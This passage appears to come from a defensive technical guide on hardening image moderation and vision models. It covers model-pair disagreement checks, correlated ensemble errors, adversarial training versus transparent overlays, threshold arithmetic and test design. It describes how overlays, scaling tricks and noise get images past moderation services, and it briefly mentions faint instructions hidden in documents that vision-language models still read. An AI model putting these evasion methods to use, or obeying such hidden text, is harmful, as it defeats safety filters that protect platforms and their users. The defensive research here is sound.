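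C = 2DS / (D + S)

where D is the share of the detector's objects that the segmenter also finds, with the same label and in roughly the same place, and S is the share of the segmenter's objects that the detector finds. A low C raises an alarm.

On driving scenes with computed attacks, the best pairs of models had an AUC of 99.9%. This means that if one attacked and one clean image were picked at random, the two models would agree less on the attacked image 99.9% of the time. When the attack was also designed to make the two models' outputs agree, the AUC was still 95%. Surprisingly, similar models made the best pairs. An attack on one also affected the other but produced different false objects, so their outputs disagreed strongly.

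A transparent overlay may hide an object without creating false ones. Suppose both models find the same nine objects in a scene, and only the segmenter also finds a gun under a pale patch. Then D is 1, S is 0.9 and C is about 0.95. Unaltered images averaged 0.91 for one pair of models in the study, so this altered image would score higher than a typical clean one. If both models missed the gun, C would be 1. A weapons filter should therefore raise an alarm whenever either model finds a weapon, even if the two agree about everything else.

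### How often several models fail together

Borkar and Chen's see-through images got past Google's system 36% of the time. Suppose a service uses three models that each miss 36% of manipulated images of weapons, and blocks an image if any model finds a weapon. If the models' errors are independent, the service misses 0.36³ = 4.7% of the images. If the models all fail on the same images, it still misses 36%.

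The real figure is probably somewhere in between. The table is based on the assumption that all three models fail on some images for the same reason, for instance because the overlay leaves almost nothing of the gun visible, and that their other errors are independent.

| Share of each model's misses with a common cause | Missed by all three | Missed by at least two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 29.5% |
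| A quarter | 11.4% | 28.3% |
| Half | 18.9% | 28.1% |
| All | 36.0% | 36.0% |

When half the misses have a common cause, the images missed for that reason account for 18 of the 18.9 points, so a fourth model could remove at most the remaining 0.9. The last column shows the miss rate of a majority vote. Even with fully independent errors, a majority vote is only slightly better than a single model because each model fails so often.

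The any-alarm rule produces fewer false alarms when the checks flag the same clean images. Three checks that each flag 2% of clean images together flag 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9% if their errors are independent, but only 2% if they all flag the same images. With independent errors, a majority rule would flag only about 0.12%. Keeping the any-alarm total at 2% with independent checks would require a false-positive rate of about 0.67% for each check, and the stricter thresholds would let more attacks through.

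Measurements on ordinary inputs suggest that models often make errors on the same inputs. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) examined three commercial systems each for images, speech and text. In every setting, the systems failed together more often than they would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of questions and 60% on another. The overlap was greater among models from the same company and among more accurate models, so using better models may make a vote less useful.

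There is less research on simple manipulations. In the test by Alecci and colleagues, random black and white dots got 30% to 46% of flagged images past each of the three services. If the services' errors were independent, about 4% of the images would get past all three, but the three rates alone are consistent with any share from zero to about 30%. The researchers have released their experimental material, which may make it possible to count the images that got past all three.

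The tests of image-scaling attacks described earlier allow an estimate of how much two checks' errors overlap. The peak-spectrum check missed 19% of the small squares and the patch check missed 46%. In total, 14% of the squares got past both checks, about halfway between the 9% expected if the errors were independent and the 19% expected if they overlapped completely. The errors overlapped this much even though one check examines frequencies and the other compares pixels.

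### Making the errors less alike

Asking the same model twice adds little. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) tested how well current models click on the item a user describes in unmanipulated screenshots. A second call to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 exposed 17% of its misses, whereas a cheaper model from another family exposed 61%, though it also flagged more items in total. Even models from different developers can share errors. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) names common training data and a common underlying model as likely causes, and a customer renting two services may not be able to tell whether they share either.

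The two weapon detectors in *Simple Transparent Adversarial Examples*, PicPurify and Sightengine, had far lower failure rates than Google and Microsoft, so pairing a specialist with a general model seems natural. But the paper's illustrations suggest that the models' failures overlap somewhat. Both pictures shown getting past PicPurify also got past Sightengine, and Google labelled one of them "grooming trimmer". If the two detectors failed independently at their published rates of 2% and 9%, only about one picture in 550 would fool both. This is only a hint, because the pictures were selected for the paper and two failures are more than PicPurify's published rate implies.

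Changing the preprocessing matters most when the model receives a different picture from the one the viewer sees. Five moderation services missed all of Shen and colleagues' transparent files, so a vote among them would have missed the files too. Flattening the files first would help every model. A service can also vary the resizing method between models, so that an image-scaling attack aimed at one method is less likely to work on the others.

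A non-neural check is useful because it makes mistakes for different reasons than a neural model does. Xia and Chen's histogram detector can fail on a sparse logo, and a frequency check can fail on a radiator grille, but neither depends on how well a model recognises a faded gun. These checks can only detect signs that a file may have been altered, so the service still needs a model or a person to judge the content.

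Adversarial training can make models more alike. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that adversarially trained models classified 48% of images correctly when the attack was built against ordinary models, but only 13% when it was built against other adversarially trained models. These were computed attacks, so the figures may not apply to overlays. Still, if the models in an ensemble need to make different errors, it is probably better not to train all of them this way.

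The service should also keep the answers separate until the final decision. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) combined several image encoders inside one vision-language model and found that the weakest encoder limited the whole model's robustness. If the answers stay separate and any single alarm is enough, a weak model can miss a weapon without stopping the others from reporting it.

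### Computation, delay and unresolved disagreements

Feature squeezing runs the model four times on each colour photograph. If the runs happen at the same time, the user waits only for the slowest, but the service still needs enough computing power for all four. A company that rents three moderation services pays three fees and sends its users' images to three suppliers.

Some checks need less computation. The detector and segmenter that Chen, Monteuuis and Petit compared took up 350 megabytes together and processed 20 frames a second, while a single detector that they had hardened against attacks took up 643 megabytes and processed 11 frames a second. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) avoids extra models by measuring inconsistencies between the layers of one model, which requires access to its internals.

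Another way to reduce computation is to run the full comparison only on doubtful images, such as those with a weapon score between 0.3 and 0.8. This fails when an overlay lowers the score to 0.05, because the model then seems confident that there is no weapon. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports eleven cases in which three separately trained models were all confident and all gave the same wrong answer, so a full comparison would have missed those too. Running the full comparison on a random sample of confident answers would at least show how often the shortcut fails.

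When the answers differ, the service still has to decide which to trust. Shi and colleagues show that disagreement can reveal an error without any labelled data, but that the outputs alone are not generally enough to prove which answer is right, since two different scenes can produce the same outputs. An extra selection step can still help. On 600 screenshots, a plain vote among three models missed 74 targets, only two fewer than three calls to one model. Asking models to score and compare the candidate answers reduced the misses to 56.

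How to handle the remaining disagreements depends on the task. A shop sorting product photographs can use the original answer and record the conflict. A site that screens for weapons could hold the image for a moderator, though false alarms would delay honest users. As with faint text, the moderator should see the version that changed the answer beside the original, here with both sets of scores.

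## How adversarial training compares

Unlike the checks described so far, adversarial training changes the model itself. It is the standard defence against computed attacks. Borkar and Chen left open whether it would also help against see-through images and faint text. The answer depends on which attacked images the model trains on, and nearly all published work uses images with very small changes.

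### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers measure a change with a norm, a formula that turns a list of numbers into a single size. Here the list is δ, the change to every colour value in the image, and the two most common norms are

‖δ‖∞ = max |δ_i|

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δ_i²)

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, however many values change. The L2 norm combines all the changes, so a limit on it allows either a large change to a few values or a tiny change to many. For changes of 3, 0, 0 and 4 levels, the L∞ norm is 4 and the L2 norm is 5.

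An attack is norm-bounded if the norm of its change to the image stays under a set limit, ε. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2023) uses typical limits. For L∞, these are 8 levels out of 255 on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. For L2, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they are about 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and about 4 on ImageNet.

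### Training on the worst change

Adversarial training solves this problem:

min_θ Σ_(x,y) max_(‖δ‖≤ε) L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

Here x is a training image, y is its correct label, and f_θ is the model with weights θ. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The inner part finds the change within the limit that raises the loss most, and the outer part chooses weights that keep the loss low after that change. If the limit is zero, this is ordinary training.

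Nobody can find the worst change exactly, so the software searches for a bad one. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Madry and colleagues, describes as repeating

x ← Π(x + s · sign(∇ₓL))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which each colour value must move to raise the loss, s is the step size, and Π moves any value that has gone past the limit back to it. One training step then works as follows:

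1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Compute the gradient and move every colour value by s in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Bring back any value that has moved beyond the limit or outside the range from 0 to 255.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Adjust the model's weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

With a limit of 8 levels and a step size of 3, a pixel value of 100 might go to 103, then 106, then 109, which the projection Π reduces to 108.

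Each repetition takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with three repetitions takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training, and training with ten takes about eleven times as much. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined ImageNet models trained with three repetitions. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) used ten on smaller images. Once trained, the model takes no longer to classify an upload than any other model of its size.

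### What current models achieve

RobustBench, a public ranking of adversarially trained models, tests each one with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares these models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust RobustBench entry for each test. The last column gives the best accuracy of any ordinary model on clean images.

| Test | Limit | Clean images | Attacked images | Best ordinary model, clean images |
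|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8 levels | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8 levels | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4 levels | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The gains against these attacks are large. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019, later rewritten with newer models) reports that several modern ImageNet classifiers without adversarial training got 0.0% of images right under an L∞ attack of 4 levels.

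The last column overstates how much clean accuracy adversarial training loses, since the best ordinary models also have better designs and often more training data. Where Bunzel could compare models with exactly the same architecture, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by an average of 8.5 points on ImageNet, 14.0 on CIFAR-100, and 7.9 (L∞) or 4.0 (L2) on CIFAR-10. With a million uploads a day, an 8.5-point loss would add 85,000 mislabelled images a day, although a filter that only has to recognise weapons might lose less accuracy than a classifier with 1,000 labels.

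Progress in adversarial training has slowed. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, and one of the four models that Reznik and colleagues picked for their November 2026 study has almost the same scores as the ImageNet leader in the table. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% for Madry and colleagues' model to 71% six years later, and that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) extrapolated from 238 training runs to estimate that the methods of the time would need thousands of years on a leading supercomputer to match human robustness.

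### How overlays and faint text compare with the limits

A white layer at 40% opacity turns a value of 100 into 0.4 × 255 + 0.6 × 100 = 162. That 62-level change is about 8 times the larger L∞ limit and 15 times the smaller one. The table gives both norms for a 224 by 224 image in which every value starts at 100.

| Change | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual limit for ImageNet | 4 levels | 4 |
| 40% white layer over the whole picture | 62 levels | 94 |
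| 40% white layer over 5% of the picture | 62 levels | 21 |
| Text 10 levels brighter, covering 2% of the picture | 10 levels | 2.2 |

To stay within 8 levels here, the white layer could be at most 5% opaque. Few people would notice it, and it would hide nothing. Under the L2 limit, a layer at 40% opacity could cover only about 9 by 9 pixels. A model's accuracy at the usual limits is therefore a very poor guide to how it handles a visible overlay.

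Raising the limit to 62 levels wouldn't solve this. An L∞ limit lets every value change independently, so two neighbouring pixels at 100 and 200 could both become 150, and the edge between them would disappear. An attack within that limit could erase the gun, but the model would still be trained to label the image "gun". A white layer at 40% opacity also changes values a lot, but it keeps 60% of the contrast at every edge.

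In an earlier version of Kaufmann and colleagues' paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of raising the limit. They scored models on six kinds of attack not used in their training, where 100 meant that a model did as well as one trained on the attack itself. Raising the L∞ limit from 4 to 32 levels lowered the average score from 42.3 to 31.8 and clean accuracy from 83.9% to 70.8%. The score against L∞ attacks rose, so testing only those would have made the larger limit look better.

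Faint text is much closer to the limits. Letters 10 levels from their background are just outside the larger L∞ limit, and in the table they fall within the L2 limit. But adversarial training only teaches a model to keep giving the same label. If someone adds a faint instruction to a scanned invoice, a robust classifier still answers "document", which counts as a success, but an OCR program or a vision-language model still reads the instruction.

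A developer could train a reading model the same way, rewarding it for producing the same transcript with and without small changes. The model might then learn to ignore letters that differ from their background by less than 8 levels. But an attacker could switch to 12 levels, and the model would probably get worse at reading faded receipts. Training encoders to ignore written words has a similar drawback, as described earlier. Training the model also doesn't help against a scaling or transparency attack that gives it a different picture from the one people see.

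### Changes the model did not train on

Adversarial training might still help indirectly, if a model that learns to resist small changes also copes better with larger ones. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* tested this on damaged CIFAR-10 photographs by comparing ordinary training, adversarial training and AutoAugment, which trains on a mix of ordinary image edits. The researchers removed the brightness and contrast edits from that mix to make the comparison fair.

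| Test images | Ordinary | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96.3% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Glass-like blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Random black and white dots | 54.3% | 68.8% | 85.6% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 85.4% | 81.4% |

Adversarial training made models worse at handling fog and low contrast, the two kinds of damage most like a white layer. The study's explanation is that computed attacks on an ordinary model consist largely of fine, high-frequency patterns, so training on them teaches the model to ignore fine detail and rely on broad shapes and shades. This helps with noise and blur, which damage fine detail, but hurts with fog and low contrast, which alter the broad shades the model relies on.

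The harm is clearer for fog than for contrast. The adversarially trained model scores 9 points lower than the ordinary model on undamaged images, and fog lowers its accuracy by a further 14.6 points, compared with 6.3 for the ordinary model. Reduced contrast lowers its accuracy by 10.3 points, compared with 14.0, so its lower score on those images comes from its lower clean accuracy. According to the paper's text, adversarial training also cut accuracy on the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%. These figures probably describe different models from those in the table, because 85.66% is higher than the ordinary model's average over all levels of contrast damage.

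The dots in the table resemble those that often got past commercial moderation services. Adversarial training improved accuracy on images with these dots by 14 points, but AutoAugment improved it by 31 and did not reduce accuracy on clean images.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested image changes that an optimisation program had made as harmful as possible. Of their eight attacks, the closest to an overlay lays coloured polygons over the photograph.

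| ImageNet model | Adversarial training | Clean images | Polygons | Snow | Average of eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | L∞, 8 levels | 54.5% | 0.7% | 15.6% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | L2, limit 5 | 56.1% | 0.3% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| ViT-base | L∞, 4 levels | 76.8% | 8.1% | 27.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | None | 86.3% | 24.3% | 0.7% | 17.7% |
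| DINOv2 | None | 86.1% | 46.2% | 14.2% | 27.7% |

For ResNet-50, adversarial training helped noticeably with snow but hardly at all with polygons. DINOv2, a large model trained on unlabelled photographs, had no adversarial training but did far better on polygons. Its size and training data may explain much of that difference, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

Someone with an image editor can't optimise each polygon, so they pose less danger than these results suggest. Without optimisation, Kaufmann and colleagues' attacks had only a moderate effect, and a model's accuracy on them correlated with its accuracy on ordinary damage such as blur and fog. An operator worried about handmade overlays will probably learn more from tests on ordinary damage than from a RobustBench score.

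Kang and colleagues also found fog to be the exception: L2 training substantially improved their models' scores on every other new attack. The Fourier study used different images and a different kind of fog, so the finding is unlikely to be specific to one dataset.

Adversarial training did better in a study of medical images. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on images damaged by contrast changes, noise, blur, compression and other edits.

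| Images | Training | Clean images | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on damaged images in four of five collections, but not in the chest X-rays for pneumonia. Accuracy was averaged over all the kinds of damage, so gains on noise and blur could hide a loss on contrast. The images were only 32 pixels wide. Mouton and colleagues note that training on similar edits might have narrowed the gap.

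Theoretical results are also mixed. A classifier may learn to recognise guns partly from the hands and holsters that usually surround them, and an overlay on the gun leaves those clues intact. Earlier work found that adversarial training can make models rely more on such clues. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) shows that L∞ training can instead reduce this reliance when the clue is only moderately common in the training data, or when the object itself is easy to recognise. The paper uses simple linear classifiers and synthetic data, so its findings are a reason to test a model on guns without holsters, and holsters without guns, but not enough to predict the result.

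People can usually recognise an object under a pale layer, so an overlay would be less of a problem for a model that classified images as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested whether adversarial training produces such models. They generated 1,008 images on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, for example over whether a picture showed a lion or a race car, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four models used to make the images agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. An average of 50% follows from the design, because exactly one of the two disagreeing models matches each person's choice, so the average is not in itself evidence against the models.

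The better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Adversarially trained models therefore still differ from people on ambiguous pictures. The study did not run the same test on ordinary models, so it does not show whether adversarial training narrowed the difference.

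### Training on overlays and text directly

If training on small computed changes prepares a model poorly for overlays, the obvious alternative is to train on overlays. For each training image, the software picks a random opacity, colour, shape and position for an overlay, blends it into the image and keeps the original label. This adds one blending step per image and no extra runs of the model.

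A stricter version keeps the min-max structure but searches over overlays instead of small changes to every pixel:

min_θ Σ_(x,y) max_(α,C,M) L(f_θ((1 − αM)x + αMC), y)

Here α is the layer's opacity, C is its colour, and M is 1 where the layer covers the picture and 0 elsewhere. A rectangular layer has eight adjustable numbers (one for opacity, three for colour and four for position and size), whereas a norm-bounded attack on a 224 by 224 image has 150,528. The software could simply try ten random layers on each image and train on the one with the highest loss. Training would then take roughly four times as much computation, about the same as PGD with three repetitions.

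This training could teach the model to treat the overlay itself as a sign of a weapon, either because the overlay is so opaque that the gun is no longer visible or because only pictures of weapons get overlays. The opacity therefore needs an upper limit, perhaps the point at which people stop recognising the object, and harmless pictures need overlays just as often.

Published studies that train on plain transparent layers and then test on them are hard to find, so the evidence here comes from related edits such as reduced contrast and fog. In the Fourier study, AutoAugment also raised ImageNet accuracy from 44.5% to 56.6% on low-contrast images and from 57.2% to 65.3% on foggy ones. In a separate experiment in that study, training on every available kind of damage except the one being tested raised accuracy on contrast from 82.3% to 90.2% but barely changed accuracy on fog.

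Training on fog-like noise failed, which showed that training edits have to resemble the real ones. A service should therefore train on layers blended the way image editors blend them, including soft edges, gradients and off-white colours.

It may also be possible to combine the two kinds of training. Kaufmann and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with PixMix, which mixes training images with complex patterns.

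| Training | Clean images | Average of eight unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PixMix | 95.1% | 15.0% |
| L∞, 4 levels | 89.3% | 37.3% |
| Both | 91.4% | 45.1% |

Adding PixMix to adversarial training improved both scores, so training on overlays might also recover some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses.

Developers can easily train a classifier to ignore text if its task never requires reading. They add random words, some of them faint, to the training images and keep the original labels. This is not an option for OCR or chatbots, where the correct response to words in an image depends on the context.

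### Several kinds of attack, and new ones

Someone who can't get a white layer past a model may try a beige one, a colour negative or a scatter of dots, so an operator might want to train against several manipulations at once. The most thorough method computes an attack of each kind for every image and trains on the most damaging one. Croce and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with L∞, L2 and L1 attacks (the L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes). Their model classified 47.2% of images correctly under all three. But training against three kinds of attack this way requires three searches per image.

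Their cheaper alternative is a model soup, a weighted average of the weights of several models:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃

The models must be closely related, so Croce and colleagues trained one robust model and briefly fine-tuned copies of it on the other attacks. The soup got 42.0% of images right under all three attacks, 5 percentage points fewer than joint training. An operator can adjust the soup's balance without further training by changing w₁, w₂ and w₃, and can choose these weights using a small set of example images. In principle, 1,000 overlaid photographs could be enough to tune a soup, but they did not test overlays.

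Training against more norms does little to protect a model from other kinds of change. When Kang and colleagues trained on L∞ and L2 attacks together, with twice the computation, their score on unfamiliar attacks rose only from 50.7 to 50.9. Both scores mean that the models did about half as well as models trained on each attack directly. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) report in *Position* that, among defences designed for several or unforeseen attacks, the best got only 3.30% of images right under the attack that affected it most.

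They conclude that developers should plan to update models after deployment instead of hoping to anticipate every attack. The difficulty is that a model fine-tuned only on a new attack loses some of its resistance to old ones. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues reduce this loss by adding a penalty to the training objective:

R = average over images of max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂

Here h(x) is the list of scores the model gives an image before converting them to probabilities, and x′ is an attacked version of that image. The penalty discourages large shifts in the scores even when the label stays the same. The gap between a model's losses on two attacks is provably limited by how far each attack can shift these scores, so reducing the shifts should help against both.

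One study introduced attacks one at a time, including one that changes an image's colours. Adding a training penalty raised the share of images classified correctly under every attack by 5.48 percentage points. The first round of training took 100 passes through the data, and each update took 10. All the images were either tiny or from a set with only ten classes, so a large moderation model might behave differently.

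A service could start an update with the images that its moderators catch. If beige overlays begin to appear, it can generate thousands of similar ones and fine-tune the model on a mixture of those, older manipulations and ordinary uploads. Even a short update takes time, so a new filter rule or contrast correction can protect the service until the new model is ready.

### Adversarial training beside the other defences

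The table compares adversarial training at the usual small limits with the three groups of checks described earlier.

| | Adversarial training | Preprocessing | Input filters | Ensemble checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulations covered | Small computed changes, some noise and blur | Transparency, scaling attacks, even layers over the whole picture | Text that OCR can read, mismatched HDR versions, traces of scaling | Any that at least one model or version gets right |
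| Guarantee | None | Flattening gives everyone the same picture if the service shows only the flattened copy | None | None |
| Effect on honest images | About 8.5 points lower accuracy on ImageNet | None on opaque images from flattening, up to 1.1% of labels changed by median repair | False alarms, such as 1 in 134 photographs for the HDR check | False alarms, such as 8.3% of ImageNet photographs for feature squeezing |
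| Computation | About 4 to 11 times ordinary training, nothing extra per upload | One blend per pixel for flattening, more for other steps | One OCR pass or more per upload | One run per model or version |
| Use with a closed service | Only by the supplier | Yes, before sending the image | Yes | Yes, but with more queries to pay for |

Some related methods, called certified defences, can prove that no change within a given limit alters the label. But a proof for changes of up to 4 levels doesn't cover a layer that changes pixels by 62.

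A service that faces both handmade and computed attacks has good reason to use adversarial training together with the other checks. Flattening and careful resizing make sure the model receives the right picture. Adversarial training can't correct a picture that the decoder got wrong, but it makes the model less sensitive to computed patterns, which flattening and resizing leave in place.

The defences can also interfere with each other. A contrast stretch that reverses a 40% white layer multiplies every difference between pixels by about 1.7, so a computed pattern of 4 levels becomes one of nearly 7, beyond the usual ImageNet limit. An attacker could exploit this by adding a layer at 90% opacity, because the stretch would then multiply differences by 10 and turn a pattern of a single level into one of 10. A service that stretches contrast should therefore include the stretch in adversarial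 training, so that training searches for the change to the uploaded image that does the most harm after the stretch.

Another option is to run a robust model beside an ordinary one. Bunzel found that MixedNUTS, which combines the two kinds of classifier, lost the least clean accuracy of the L∞ entries for CIFAR-10. It scored 4.3 points below the best ordinary model, while the entries averaged 12 points below. A weapons filter could instead keep the two models separate and apply the any-alarm rule. The ordinary model, trained on overlays, would cover faded guns, and the robust one would cover computed patterns.

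If nearly all of a site's attackers use image editors, adversarial training at the usual limits helps the site little and still makes labels less accurate for honest users. The site would do better to use the extra computation for training with overlays. Adversarial training is more worthwhile when an attacker can download the model, or one much like it, and take time to compute changes to an image. None of the preprocessing steps described earlier reliably stops that attacker, but adversarial training at least makes the attack harder.

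## Setting thresholds, testing the defences and counting the cost

Suppose a photo-sharing site receives a million uploads a day, 100 of them manipulated. The 100 is an assumption, because measurements from real sites are hard to find, but manipulated images are surely rare on most sites. Their rarity affects the site's thresholds as much as the quality of its checks does.

### Why most alarms are false

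A check that detects 95% of manipulated images and wrongly flags 1% of the others catches 95 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest uploads, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 106 is correct. For any check, the share of correct alarms is

dπ / (dπ + f(1−π))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-positive rate and π is the share of uploads that someone has manipulated.

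If a moderator needs a minute per image, these 10,094 alarms take 168 hours a day to review, or about 24 people working seven hours each. Moderators who see a hundred harmless pictures for every real attack will probably also start to approve flagged images by reflex.

A second check on the flagged images can remove most of the false alarms. If it detects 90% of manipulated images, wrongly flags 1% of the others and makes its errors independently of the first check, about 86 manipulated images and 100 false alarms remain. Nearly half of the alarms are then correct, and reviewing them all takes about three hours. But the site misses 14 or 15 manipulated images a day instead of 5.

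The best arrangement changes when attacks become common. If a new trick spreads to 10,000 of the day's uploads, about half of the first check's alarms are correct, and the site may prefer to send them straight to human reviewers.

### When two checks make the same mistakes

If the checks are not independent, the number of catches hardly changes, but the number of false alarms could range from 0 to 9,999. The first check misses 5 of the 100 manipulated images and the second misses 10, so between 85 and 90 are caught by both.

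| Share of the first check's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms left | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 46% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| 100% | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Two checks that both respond to low contrast will flag the same photographs of snow and fog, so the second will remove few of the first one's false alarms. A contrast check is better paired with one that wrongly flags different unmanipulated images, even if that check's detection rate is a little lower.

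The operator can measure the overlap by running both checks on honest uploads, but this takes a large sample. In 10,000 honest images, the first check raises about 100 false alarms. If the second check repeats one of them, the true share of repeats could be from 0.2% to 5.4%, or about 20 to 540 false alarms a day. With 100,000 images and ten repeats, the range narrows to about 50 to 180 a day.

An operator can set the thresholds according to how many images its moderators can review. If they can review 600 a day, the site can handle about 500 false alarms, a combined false-positive rate of 0.05%. It could use the spare capacity to loosen the first check. Suppose that flagging 5% of unmanipulated images instead of 1% raised the first check's detection rate to 99%. The second check would then receive about 50,000 images, and the two checks together would catch 89 manipulated images and raise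 500 false alarms. Catching three or four more manipulated images isn't worth 400 more false alarms for a shop, but it may be for a site that screens for weapons.

### Cheap steps for every image, costly ones for a few

For this site, the checks from the earlier sections fit together as follows:

1. For every upload, the software decodes the file once, flattens it, discards any HDR gain map and shrinks it with area scaling. It stores the resulting copy and shows only that copy to users and moderators.
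2. For every upload, the model classifies the image and a contrast-corrected version of it, and OCR software reads the text once. The site blocks a plainly visible weapon at this point. A disagreement between the two versions, or suspicious text, sends the image to step 3.
3. For the roughly 1% of images that reach this step, the software runs five more OCR passes, at other sizes and with amplified contrast. A vision-language model without access to tools also examines the picture.
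4. If step 3 confirms the alarm or can't settle it, a moderator decides.

Step 1 raises no alarms, so it produces no false positives even across a million images. This is a good reason to solve as much of the problem as possible there. Step 2 is the weak point, because an image that passes it never reaches the more thorough checks.

*Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a similar design for a platform that receives hundreds of millions of videos a day. A light model discards the low-risk videos, and a large multimodal model examines only the rest.

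### Computing and delay

Published measurements cover most of the steps, though not on this site's uploads. *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders* measured loading speeds of 17.4 to 40.1 full-size camera photographs a second on machines with 16 virtual processors, using the fastest decoder on each. *OCRia-nano-1* (2026) reads 27.8 document pages a second on a machine of that size. *Streaming artificial intelligence for cross-centre analysis of robotic prostatectomy workflows* (2026) reports that classifying a frame of surgical video took 10.49 milliseconds, from image file to answer, on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). The document reader in *PaddleOCR-VL-1.5* (2026), used here as a substitute for the vision-language model, handled 1.4 to 2.0 pages a second, also on an A100.

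| Step | Images a day | Speed | Time needed a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode | 1,000,000 | 17–40 a second (measured) | 7–16 hours |
| Flatten, shrink, correct contrast | 1,000,000 | 50 ms on one processor (assumed) | 1 hour |
| Read the text once | 1,000,000 | 27.8 a second (measured) | 10 hours |
| Classify two versions | 1,000,000 | 10.5 ms per version (measured) | 6 GPU hours |
| Read the text five more times | 10,094 | 27.8 a second (measured) | 30 minutes |
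| Vision-language model | 10,094 | 1.4–2.0 a second (measured) | 1.4–2 GPU hours |
| Moderator | 186 | 1 minute each (assumed) | 3 hours |

The steps that don't use a GPU take 18 to 27 hours in total on a 16-processor machine. If the busiest hour has three times the average traffic, the site needs up to 3.4 such machines, which means four in practice. One A100 would be almost fully occupied during that hour, and queues grow quickly on a machine with little spare capacity, so the site should have two.

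The choice of OCR software could change these totals considerably. *PP-OCRv6* (2026) reports that just finding the text in a large image took 317 to 2,327 milliseconds on ordinary processors, depending on model size. In *WebPII* (2026), Tesseract, a widely used free program, took 453 milliseconds to read a screenshot.

An ordinary upload would wait about 0.6 to 1 second, mostly for decoding and OCR. A suspicious one would wait longer. In the *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), one GPU processed 10.21 pages a second while handling 64 requests at once, but one request in ten took more than 9.6 seconds. Until the checks finish, the site could show a suspicious photograph only to its uploader.

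Sending all million images to the vision-language model would keep six to nine A100s running constantly at PaddleOCR-VL's speed, but would need little more than one GPU at OCRia-1's speed. As these models get faster, delay and false alarms become more important reasons than computing load to reserve them for a few images.

### Building a fair test

All the arithmetic above depends on detection and false-positive rates that the operator has to measure on its own system:

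1. Draw a clean set at random from several weeks of real uploads, and have people remove any manipulated images. Add extra examples of rare kinds, such as transparent logos, HDR photographs and faded receipts, and report their results separately.
2. Record how the current system answers each unedited image.
3. Apply each manipulation at several strengths to images that the system handles correctly.
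4. Ask people whether the meaning survives, and drop the versions where it doesn't.
5. Report detection and false-positive rates together, with confidence intervals.
6. Repeat the test after every change to a decoder, resizer, OCR program or model.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) show why the clean set should come from real traffic. They tested seven systems that recognise fake login pages by their appearance, using pages that criminals had put online. All seven did worse than their creators had reported. One system detected 78% of the fake pages but also flagged 94% of the legitimate ones.

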